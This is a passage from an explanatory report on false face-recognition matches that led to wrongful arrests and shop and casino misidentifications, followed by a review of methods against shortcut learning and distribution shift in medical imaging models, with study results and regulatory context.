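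Reports of how long Lipps was in jail range from four months to six. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* quotes her lawsuit, which puts her arrest in July 2025 and her time in jail at six months. An earlier article, Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, gives four, five and six months in different places, but it also dates her release to 24 December. If she was arrested in July, she spent between 146 and 176 days in jail, or roughly five to six months. The four-month figure seems to be the time she spent in jail in Tennessee before officers took her to North Dakota.

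Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected Lipps of using a false military identity card to withdraw money from banks. She lived about 1,200 miles away and says she had never been to the state. Her lawyer obtained bank records that showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Her bills went unpaid while she was in jail, and she lost her house, car and dog. The court dismissed the case, but prosecutors can bring the charges again, and Fargo's police chief said the investigation would continue.

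In Richardson's case, the search gave an "85 percent match" between him and footage of a man who had sold a stolen car in Jacksonville. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. Time cards showed he was at work during the sale, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

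Police in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021 on a Maryland warrant for bank fraud. Her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland, according to Eurasia Review.

How long each person spent in jail had little to do with the strength of the match. Dillon was out within a day despite having a higher score than Richardson, although scores from different systems may not be comparable. The three longest detentions all involved a warrant from another state. Lipps and Richardson each spent weeks or months in a local jail before reaching the place where they had been charged.

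### Why the search failed, and why police made the arrest

In each case, the search returned an innocent person's photo, and officers then treated that person as the offender. Poor images, a large gallery or higher error rates for some groups could explain the first failure, but the second depends on how officers investigated.

If the ACLU is right about which pictures and which system police used, a poor image and a very large gallery most likely caused the false match to Dillon. An officer who watched the footage described the suspect as a white man, so the high false match rates that some algorithms have for Black people probably don't explain the match. How police investigated best explains the arrest, because O'Connell already had information that pointed away from Dillon.

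In Robert Williams's case, the evidence most strongly suggests that the image caused the false match. The gallery contained both his current and his expired driving licence photographs, but according to the ACLU, the search returned only the expired one. If the search had matched the features that distinguish Williams from other people, it would probably have returned both. The expired photograph may have matched because of something incidental, such as the lighting or the angle of the head.

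Williams is Black, and demographic differences in accuracy may also have contributed. The company that supplied Detroit's system recommended algorithms from two developers, Rank One and NEC. The ACLU notes that in NIST's 2019 tests, both of Rank One's algorithms misidentified Black people far more often than White people, while NEC had not submitted an algorithm to that part of the tests. But a group's higher error rate can't establish what caused this error, since an equally poor picture of a White man might also have produced a false match. The arrest again resulted from the investigation, which Detroit's police chief at the time called "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

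The same chief said that face recognition used alone would misidentify people 96% of the time. That figure may reflect the length of candidate lists more than the software's accuracy. Only one person on a list can be the offender, so in a list of 25 people at least 24, or 96%, are wrong even when the search works perfectly.

It is unclear why the searches returned Woodruff, Lipps or Richardson. Gallery size is a plausible cause in Lipps's case, because the software used, from Clearview AI, searches billions of photographs collected from the web. Her lawsuit claims that she did not look like the woman in the video. If so, a careful comparison of the pictures should have ruled her out. In all three cases, failures in the investigation best explain the arrest, because the only known evidence besides the match came from people comparing faces. In Kimberlee Williams's case, too little is known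 about the image, the gallery or the officers' checks to judge what caused the false match or the arrest.

Poor security footage is a kind of distribution shift. To show that it caused a particular false match, an investigator would have to repeat the search with a clear picture of the real offender. If the innocent person no longer appeared in the results, the poor footage was probably the cause. If they still appeared, a resemblance between the two people or a weakness of the algorithm would be more likely.

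### Why the known cases are a minimum

In April 2026, the ACLU described Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth person in the United States publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after police relied on a false face match. By June, Reason was reporting at least 15 such cases since 2019, and the ACLU used the same figure of 15 in its complaint of 13 July.

That complaint names 14 people arrested since 2019, including Dillon. It leaves out Jason Killinger, whom police arrested in a Nevada casino in 2023, and Alain Vizcay Osorio, arrested in Kentucky in 2024. Adding them gives at least 16 by November 2026, even if one of them is the ACLU's fifteenth person. Mealey's *Judge Agrees To Send AI Misidentification Case Back To State Court* (2024) describes a lawsuit by a man who may be a seventeenth. He says that AI wrongly identified him as a robber in Houston when he was 2,000 miles away,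 and that other people assaulted and raped him in custody. No court had ruled on his claims when that report appeared.

The true number is probably higher, because people can only report a false match if they find out about it. According to the ACLU, the Washington Post obtained records from police departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations that used face recognition, and found that police had routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. A defendant who doesn't know that police got their name from a face recognition search may blame the witness who picked them from a line-up.

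Cases can also take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams's arrest became public nearly five years after it happened, and Christopher Gatlin's, in St Louis in August 2021, after more than three. Some wrongful arrests from 2024 and 2025 may therefore not be on any list yet, so the recent totals can't show whether such arrests are becoming more or less common.

Nobody knows how many arrests in the United States have followed a face search, so we can't calculate an error rate from the count either. Sixteen mistakes would be 1.6% of 1,000 arrests but 0.016% of 100,000. We also can't use the list to estimate how much more often false matches lead to arrests of Black people without knowing how often police search for people of each race, and whether some groups' cases are more likely to reach a lawyer or a newspaper.

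### A match as a lead, and what the courts have decided

Police usually respond to these cases by saying that a match is only a lead. Under Jacksonville Beach's written policy, search results are "strictly investigative leads". After Dillon sued, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office said the officer had been wrong to treat a face search alone as grounds for an arrest. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office ran the search, said that if anyone brought him a match as grounds for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. His office denies that face recognition was necessarily the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest.

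On this view, the officers failed and the software worked as intended. A good argument for it is that a false lead does no lasting harm if a detective checks an alibi and moves on. But the rule helps little if it doesn't define what counts as a check. The ACLU points out that the Jacksonville Beach policy calls for officers to make their own "identity determination" without explaining how. An officer could think that showing a witness a line-up satisfies the rule, even though the suspect's photograph is in the line-up because of the search.

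Detroit closed that gap when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), it did not admit liability. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) sets out the main rules:

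- Police may not hold a line-up based only on a face match. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
- A match and a line-up together are never enough for an arrest warrant. Two supervisors must approve the application.
- A line-up may not use the photograph that the search returned, and nobody may tell the witness that face recognition produced a lead. The witness sees one photograph at a time and must say how confident they are.
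- Analysts must record the quality of the probe. They must also record how many other photographs of the suggested person were in the database but did not come up, as happened with Williams's current licence.

The city also had to audit its cases back to 2017 and tell prosecutors about any in which an arrest or warrant was based only on a face match, or only on a match and a line-up. The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

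A settlement binds only the parties, and courts have given less clear protection against wrongful arrest. Woodruff argued that the match and the line-up had not given police probable cause, the evidence they need for an arrest. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the lawsuit. She ruled that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and that the officer had not immediately known of any evidence that would have cleared Woodruff. Her lawyer said he planned to appeal.

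Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, took a firmer line on 6 November 2026, when he refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit over his arrest. Police in Florence had arrested Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denied wrongdoing and sought the dismissal. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

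Meredith also declined, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith saw good reason to believe that a judge would have refused the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue, but Meredith did not decide whether Osorio's allegations are true.

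The two decisions are compatible because Osorio accuses the detective of relying on the match alone, while in Woodruff's case a victim had also picked her from a line-up. The Kentucky ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a line-up built around a lookalike counts as corroboration. That question matters more in practice, since most of the known wrongful arrests involved such an identification. Both decisions came from federal trial courts, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow them.

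### False matches in shops and casinos

False matches by businesses can also harm people. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers around the shops, searched them, told them to leave, called the police on them or accused them in front of friends and family.

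The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had filled its gallery with tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality pictures from security cameras and employees' phones. It also alleged that the company did not test the system's accuracy before using it and had no procedure for tracking how often it was wrong. False matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly White ones. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had tested the technology in a limited number of shops and stopped using it more than three years earlier. It agreed to a settlement that banned it for five years from using face recognition for surveillance.

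If the FTC is right, poor images, demographic error and the lack of checks all contributed. But a settlement doesn't prove the allegations, and without the missing records we can't tell how much each factor mattered. A shop alert also leaves less time for checking than a police search. Staff had to decide what to do while the customer was still in the shop, whereas O'Connell had more than seven months between the match and the warrant.

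In September 2023, face-recognition software at the Peppermill casino in Reno matched Killinger to a man whom the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Killinger showed a police officer several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's, but that the officer suspected he had conspired with somebody at the state licensing department to get a false licence. The officer's supervisor told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. Killinger says he spent several hours in handcuffs.

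In a deposition in January 2026, the officer took full responsibility and testified that the arrest should never have happened without corroboration. The police investigation best explains this arrest, because the officer had the evidence that should have corrected the match. The reason the casino's software made the match is unknown, because the supplier's name is not public. Killinger's lawsuit alleges that Reno police have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches. Even if that is true, it doesn't mean that thousands of people were misidentified, because an arrest without enough evidence can be unlawful even when the software has found the right person.

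## Which remedies have been shown to work

Better checks by police can stop a false match from leading to an arrest, but they don't make false matches less likely. To reduce the errors themselves, developers can change the training data or the training method, and users can adjust a model after installing it. Most of the evidence below comes from medicine.

### Adding another hospital's data

A second hospital's scans can include kinds of image that the first hospital lacked. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how often adding a second hospital's scans to the training data helps, using public chest X-ray collections from Boston, Stanford, NIH and Spain. For each of nine labels, they trained one DenseNet-121 on X-rays from a single hospital and another on X-rays from that hospital and a second one. They then compared the two networks on held-out images from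 both hospitals, making 108 comparisons in total.

The researchers divided the test patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each of two hospitals, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where it was lowest. The extra training data came from one of the two test hospitals, so the conditions were as favourable as possible. Even so, adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). When the researchers kept the number of training images the same, accuracy fell in 51%.

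Compton and colleagues attribute the harm from added data to the shortcut that Zech and colleagues had studied, in which a network uses the hospital as a clue to disease. For example, 6.8% of the Boston images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.3% of the NIH images. Using the hospital as a clue would raise accuracy for sick patients in Boston and healthy patients at NIH, and lower it for healthy patients in Boston and sick patients at NIH. Of the 47 comparisons in which the added data did harm, 37 showed this pattern. A lower overall share of sick patients can also make a network give lower scores and so miss more of them, but that alone would not readily produce the same pattern.

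Extra data almost always helped networks detect an enlarged heart but seldom helped with pneumonia, which is harder to see. Discarding images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals often helped, but some networks trained on the balanced data did worse than networks trained on one hospital alone. Adding hospitals is safest when every hospital supplies both sick and healthy patients, in about the same ratio. Networks trained on DeGrave and colleagues' small COVID-19 dataset, in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals, did better on X-rays from new sources than networks trained on a dataset about twenty times larger.

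### Giving more weight to the exceptions

If developers know about a shortcut, they can give more weight to the training scans that contradict it. In the lesion-and-mark example, the scanner mark agrees with the diagnosis in 950 of 1,000 training scans and disagrees in 50. Counting each of those 50 scans 19 times makes the mark uninformative. Repeating the earlier calculation with these weights gives 1.39 for the lesion, as before, and zero for the mark.

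Worst-group training, also called GroupDRO, adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is:

minimise over f: max over g of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | group g]

Here g runs over groups such as "sick, with the mark" and "healthy, with the mark". The procedure raises the weight of the groups with the largest current loss. A rule that follows the mark is wrong for every patient in the two groups where the mark misleads. Following the lesion instead gives a 20% error rate in each of the four groups, which is better when rules are judged by their worst group, but it loses the 15 percentage points of accuracy that the mark provided at the training hospital.

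Both methods need a group label for every training scan. They can also fail with large networks, which can memorise the 50 exceptions. Once a network gets every training scan right with high confidence, the loss is close to zero in every group, and reweighting the groups has little effect.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, compared GroupDRO with ordinary training for detecting pneumothorax on Stanford X-rays. They added an artificial shortcut (faint noise, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place) that agreed with the diagnosis 95% of the time. When the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, sensitivity fell by 94 percentage points with ordinary training and 99 with GroupDRO for the noise, 91 and 98 for the fixed square, and 79 and 70 for the randomly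 placed square. The researchers used recommended settings without tuning them for these data, so GroupDRO might do better if tuned.

A remedy that takes less computation is to retrain only the network's last layer. The developer keeps the features the network has learned and refits the weights that combine them, using a small set of scans in which the shortcut does not predict the diagnosis. This works only if the earlier layers have learned the signs of disease.

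Boland and colleagues' results suggest that networks trained on images with a shortcut sometimes still learn about the disease itself. One of their networks learned from images in which a randomly placed square always indicated the diagnosis. Its AUC was 0.55 on test images where squares were equally common in sick and healthy patients, but 0.70 on images with no squares, compared with 0.75 for a network trained without the shortcut. The network had evidently learned something about the disease but relied on the square when one was present. When the shortcut was noise, however, the AUC stayed at 0.49 even on clean images. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* found that deeper layers mostly lost the intended feature, which is a further reason for caution.

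### Separating the disease from the shortcut

Another approach is to train a network to keep information about the disease apart from information about the shortcut. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of doing this. Their networks turned each image into two short lists of numbers, z₁ and z₂, and predicted the disease from z₁ and the shortcut from z₂. Training minimised:

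average prediction loss + λ D(z₁, z₂)

D measures how strongly the two lists depend on each other, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that dependence. One version of D was distance correlation, which is zero only if the lists are independent. Another used a second network to estimate how much information the lists share. An adversarial method used a single list instead, and added a penalty if a classifier could predict the shortcut from it.

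In one test, the disease was pleural effusion and the shortcut was the patient's sex. The researchers selected Stanford X-rays so that 95% showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. They tested the networks on images with no link between sex and disease, and on images with the link reversed. A second test used retinal scans, with drusen (small deposits under the retina) as the disease and an artificial filter as the shortcut. The table gives the AUC, with the standard deviation over five training runs in brackets.

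| Method | Effusion, no link | Effusion, link reversed | Drusen, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 (0.01) | 0.46 (0.04) | 0.74 (0.15) |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 (0.02) | 0.84 (0.05) | 0.90 (0.09) |
| Adversarial | 0.83 (0.01) | 0.64 (0.04) | 0.93 (0.05) |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 (0.03) | 0.49 (0.09) | 0.88 (0.05) |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 (0.01) | 0.85 (0.04) | 0.98 (0.00) |
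| Shared information | 0.88 (0.01) | 0.85 (0.03) | 0.97 (0.01) |

Rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often, accounted for nearly all of the gain on chest X-rays. Adding distance correlation raised the AUC by only 0.01, well within the spread between runs. It helped more on the retinal scans, where the shortcut was artificial. It also removed more information about the shortcut. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from the disease list with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% after both methods and 50% by chance. Estimating shared information worked about as well, but training on the chest X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

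All the methods that Müller and Berens compared with ordinary training used a label for the shortcut on every training image, and each experiment involved one known shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues' results with cropped X-rays suggest that a network may switch to another shortcut when the first disappears. The tested methods also helped less when the shortcut was more weakly correlated with the label in the training data. On a test with handwritten digits, none helped much until the shortcut agreed with the label more than 85% of the time.

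### Clean teachers and added noise

Boland and colleagues' own method avoids labelling the shortcut in every image. They trained a "teacher" network on a fifth of the data, chosen to be free of the shortcut. A "student" network then trained on the rest, where the shortcut agreed with the diagnosis every time. The student had to predict the labels and also match the teacher's predictions, both at its output and at layers along the way:

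loss = cross-entropy + Σᵢ αᵢ KL(student's prediction at layer i ‖ teacher's prediction at layer i)

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and αᵢ sets the importance of each layer. The researchers trained the networks on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on X-rays from Boston. The table gives the AUC.

| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Random square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
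| With a clean teacher | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary, without the shortcut | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The student networks did about as well on the Boston images as a network trained on data without the shortcut. Matching the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final output raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.69 on Stanford images with the noise shortcut. The method also reduced reliance on the shortcut in skin images when the teacher was trained on only 56 images.

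The shortcuts were artificial, so the researchers knew exactly which images were free of them. A hospital would have to assemble a clean set itself, and to do that it would need to recognise the shortcut first. Boland and colleagues point out that shortcuts in medical data are numerous and hard to identify in advance.

Adding noise to the training images requires no such knowledge. In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia using only 509 X-rays from Spain. In one version, they added four common kinds of random noise, such as scattered black and white dots, so that the network would rely less on fine details that vary between machines. They tested the network on 97 more images from the Spanish sources and 849 from Germany and the United States.

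| Measure | Spain, without noise | Spain, with noise | New sources, without noise | New sources, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| Specificity | 0.778 | 0.725 | 0.825 | 0.837 |

The AUC rose on the new sources and fell on the familiar ones. The paper's abstract reports a smaller gap between the two on all five measures, but its tables show this for only three. The gap in specificity grew from 0.046 to 0.112, which is misleading because specificity rose slightly on the new sources and fell in Spain. Developers should look at performance on the new and familiar sources separately, since a method can narrow the gap just by making the model worse on the familiar ones.

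Mai and Hall found that noise helped but still left a large performance gap when the COVID-19 and pneumonia images came from unrelated hospital networks, as in many early COVID-19 datasets. They suspect that the models kept using shortcuts.

### Special methods against well-tuned ordinary training

Researchers have proposed many training methods to help models work in new settings, and they often report that their method beats ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) checked such claims under equal conditions. It introduced DomainBed, which contained seven image datasets, each divided into several sources, or domains. One dataset, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers trained models on all the domains but one and tested them on the one left out.

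"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared ordinary training with eight other methods, including GroupDRO, invariant risk minimisation and methods that make features look alike across domains. The study tested each method with the same network designs and 20 random choices of settings such as the learning rate, then repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table compares the average accuracy, in per cent, of ordinary training in this study with the best results in earlier papers.

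| Dataset | Best earlier result | Well-tuned ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| PACS | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Part of this improvement came from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz using a larger network than most earlier work on two of these datasets, and from varying the training images by cropping, flipping and recolouring them. Their comparison of all the methods with the same network and image changes is therefore more informative, and ordinary training matched the best of the other methods there too.

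They also pointed out that a developer preparing a model for an unknown hospital has no scores from that hospital to use in choosing a method's settings. A method that works only when its settings are chosen by their scores on the test domain is therefore incomplete.

Salaudeen and colleagues found that most popular tests like DomainBed can't expose shortcuts, so a method that removes shortcuts has little to gain on them. DomainBed's results therefore don't prove that special methods are useless. When Müller and Berens reversed the correlation that the shortcut relied on in their test, several methods helped greatly.

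*Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) presents a later method that tries to make the whole distribution of losses similar across domains. The paper reports that the method beat GroupDRO by 2.8% on PACS and 10.1% on DomainNet, another part of DomainBed. These results come from the method's inventors, and a method that beats GroupDRO may not beat ordinary training.

*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a medical comparison using intensive-care patients' records instead of scans. Its method targets shortcuts created by which patients a hospital enrols. Suppose a measurement is the sum of a disease effect and an age effect, each +1 or −1, plus bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. At one clinic, 90% of sick patients are old and 90% of healthy ones are young, so guessing the disease from age is wrong 10% of the time there, but 90% of the time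 at a clinic with the opposite pattern. Subtracting the age effect leaves only the disease effect and the noise, and guessing the disease from the sign of the result is wrong 2.3% of the time at both clinics.

DISCERN tries to do this without being told that age is the problem. It compares at least three groups of patients, finds the combination of features, U, whose link to the disease changes between them, and removes the evidence that U carries:

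evidence for disease = ln [P(z | sick) / P(z | healthy)] − ln [P(U | sick) / P(U | healthy)]

Here z is everything the model has extracted from the patient's record. The researchers trained the method on one American database and tested whether it could predict deaths in another. The table gives the AUC in each direction.

| Method | eICU to MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV to eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, DISCERN's network | 0.782 | 0.777 |
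| DISCERN | 0.818 | 0.812 |
| Ordinary training, data types combined early | 0.808 | 0.783 |
| Ordinary training, data types combined late | 0.793 | 0.792 |
| GroupDRO | 0.810 | 0.778 |
| CORAL (makes features look alike) | 0.805 | 0.774 |
| SWAD-style (averages weights during training) | 0.820 | 0.790 |

DISCERN scored about 0.036 higher than ordinary training of the same network. Ordinary training of a different network came within 0.010 of DISCERN in one direction and 0.020 in the other, and the SWAD-style method slightly outperformed DISCERN in the first direction. GroupDRO and CORAL performed about as well as ordinary training, as they did in DomainBed. The researchers call these results exploratory because they had looked at some of the test patients in earlier work.

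The method also depends on using the right variables to describe patients. On artificial data with the enrolment pattern reversed, it raised the AUC for the hidden disease from 0.043 to 0.883 when the researchers supplied the underlying variables, but only to 0.118 when it had to learn them from the data. An earlier version scored 0.711 on records, including brain scans, of patients tested for Alzheimer's disease. Ordinary training scored 0.738, and Zhu and colleagues do not claim an improvement.

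### Adjusting a model to one hospital

A hospital that has its own labelled scans can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on those scans. This can correct errors from almost any kind of shift, including a change in how doctors define the disease, but the model may learn a local shortcut. At a hospital where the scanner mark matches the diagnosis only 5% of the time, enough fine-tuning would change the mark's weight from 2.94 to −2.94. The model would again be 95% accurate, but it would fail again when the hospital replaced the scanner.

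Local labels can also be too few to retrain a whole network safely. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Zhu and colleagues, found that sepsis-prediction models performed worse when moved between three intensive-care databases, and that the best way to adapt them depended on the target data.

Changing only the threshold needs much less data, and it has the clearest measured benefit in breast screening. In Scotland, new thresholds removed most of Mia's excess recalls but caused it to miss some cancers. Changing the threshold can't help a model that ranks cases poorly, and the threshold needs resetting when the images change. The same limits apply to thresholds for face matches.

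Some methods need only unlabelled scans. Many networks rescale the numbers inside them using averages recorded during training, and replacing those with averages from the new hospital can offset a change in brightness or contrast. Another method estimates how common the disease is. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and flags 24% of patients at the new hospital. If π is the share with the disease:

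0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.24, so π = 0.20

The model can then raise its probabilities to suit a prevalence of 20%. But it would also flag 24% of cases if the prevalence were 5% and a new scanner had lowered its specificity to 79%. Raising the probabilities would then cause more false alarms.

A third approach adjusts the network to make it more confident in its answers on the new images. This can help when most of the answers are already right. But the lesion-and-mark model is 91% confident on average at a hospital where it is right half the time, so making it more confident would only strengthen its reliance on the mark. None of the clinical studies described here measured how well these adjustments work on patients as they arrive.

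### Testing before use

The most direct safeguard is to test a model on a hospital's own patients before anyone acts on its results, as the London team did. Such a test reveals excess recalls quickly, but measuring missed cancers takes far longer. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires roughly 138 women with cancer. At the rate found in London, a service would have to screen about 17,500 women to include that many, then wait for the cancers that screening missed to appear.

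A developer without data from the new hospital can estimate performance there by leaving out each training hospital in turn, training on the others and testing on the one left out. DomainBed includes this procedure for choosing settings. The estimate can be rough with only two training hospitals, as in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study. Networks trained at one hospital averaged an AUC of 0.706 at the other, while the network trained on both scored 0.815 in Indiana. Leaving one hospital out therefore underestimated the Indiana score by about 0.11, and testing at the training hospitals overestimated it by about 0.12.

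Summary statistics from the new hospital can also help a developer estimate a model's accuracy there, but only if they cover whatever has changed. Suppose the hospital reports that the scanner mark is equally common among its sick and healthy patients. If the developer reweights the original test scans to match, the estimated accuracy of the rule that follows the mark drops from 95% to 50%, which is correct. If the hospital reports only that half its scans have the mark, the estimate stays at 95%, because half the original scans had it too.

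### Monitoring, and what regulators require

After installation, a hospital can track how many patients the model flags. If a model normally flags 10% of women, it would rarely flag more than 19% in a group of 100 by chance. Mia's recall rate rose well above that after the software upgrade, so checking the first hundred women on each machine would usually have revealed the problem. But the share flagged can stay the same while accuracy drops sharply, for example if the scanner mark remained equally common but no longer indicated disease.

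American rules don't generally require a program to be tested separately at each hospital. According to Boland and colleagues, developers often have to show that a new program is as safe as an existing one, and the Food and Drug Administration asks them in its guidance to explain how they will handle newly discovered sources of bias. US law also lets a manufacturer seek advance approval for planned updates, which can include retraining, if it sets out how it will test them.

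The European Union's AI Act will go further once its rules for high-risk systems take effect. It requires makers to monitor these systems after sale, and the organisations that use them to monitor their operation according to the maker's instructions. The training and test data must also suit the setting where the system is meant to work, but the Act doesn't require a trial at every hospital. These duties were due to start in 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. EU law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to monitor their products.

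### Matching the remedy to the shift

The right remedy depends on what has changed, and on what the hospital or developer knows about it.

| Remedy | Shift it can address | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hospitals | Kinds of image missing from the training data | Consistent labels and similar disease rates |
| Reweighting or worst-group training | A different mix of subgroups, or a known shortcut | A group label for every training scan |
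| Retraining the last layer | A known shortcut | A small labelled set in which the shortcut is uninformative |
| Separating features | A known shortcut | A shortcut label for every training scan |
| Clean teacher | A shortcut that somebody can keep out of the teacher's data | A small, clean, labelled set |
| Added noise | Differences in image quality | No extra labels |
| New threshold | A change in prevalence, or scores that are all too high or too low | Local diagnoses, including missed cases |
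| Fine-tuning | Most shifts, including a new definition of the disease | Labelled local scans, again after each major change |
| Adapting to unlabelled scans | A change of scanner or of prevalence | Knowledge of which one changed |
| Monitoring | Sudden changes in scores or images | A stable baseline, and diagnoses to detect misses |

None of these remedies enables a model to identify a disease that was missing from its training data, unless developers add examples of the disease and retrain the model. Until then, the model has to abstain and refer the case to a doctor.

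Group information is often the hardest requirement to meet. Hospitals usually record age and sex, but they may not record whether an X-ray shows a chest drain or how a machine processed the image. Boland and colleagues note that hospitals keep such records inconsistently. Someone can add the missing labels to a few hundred scans by hand, as the radiologist did for the pneumothorax cases, but only after suspecting that drains might matter.
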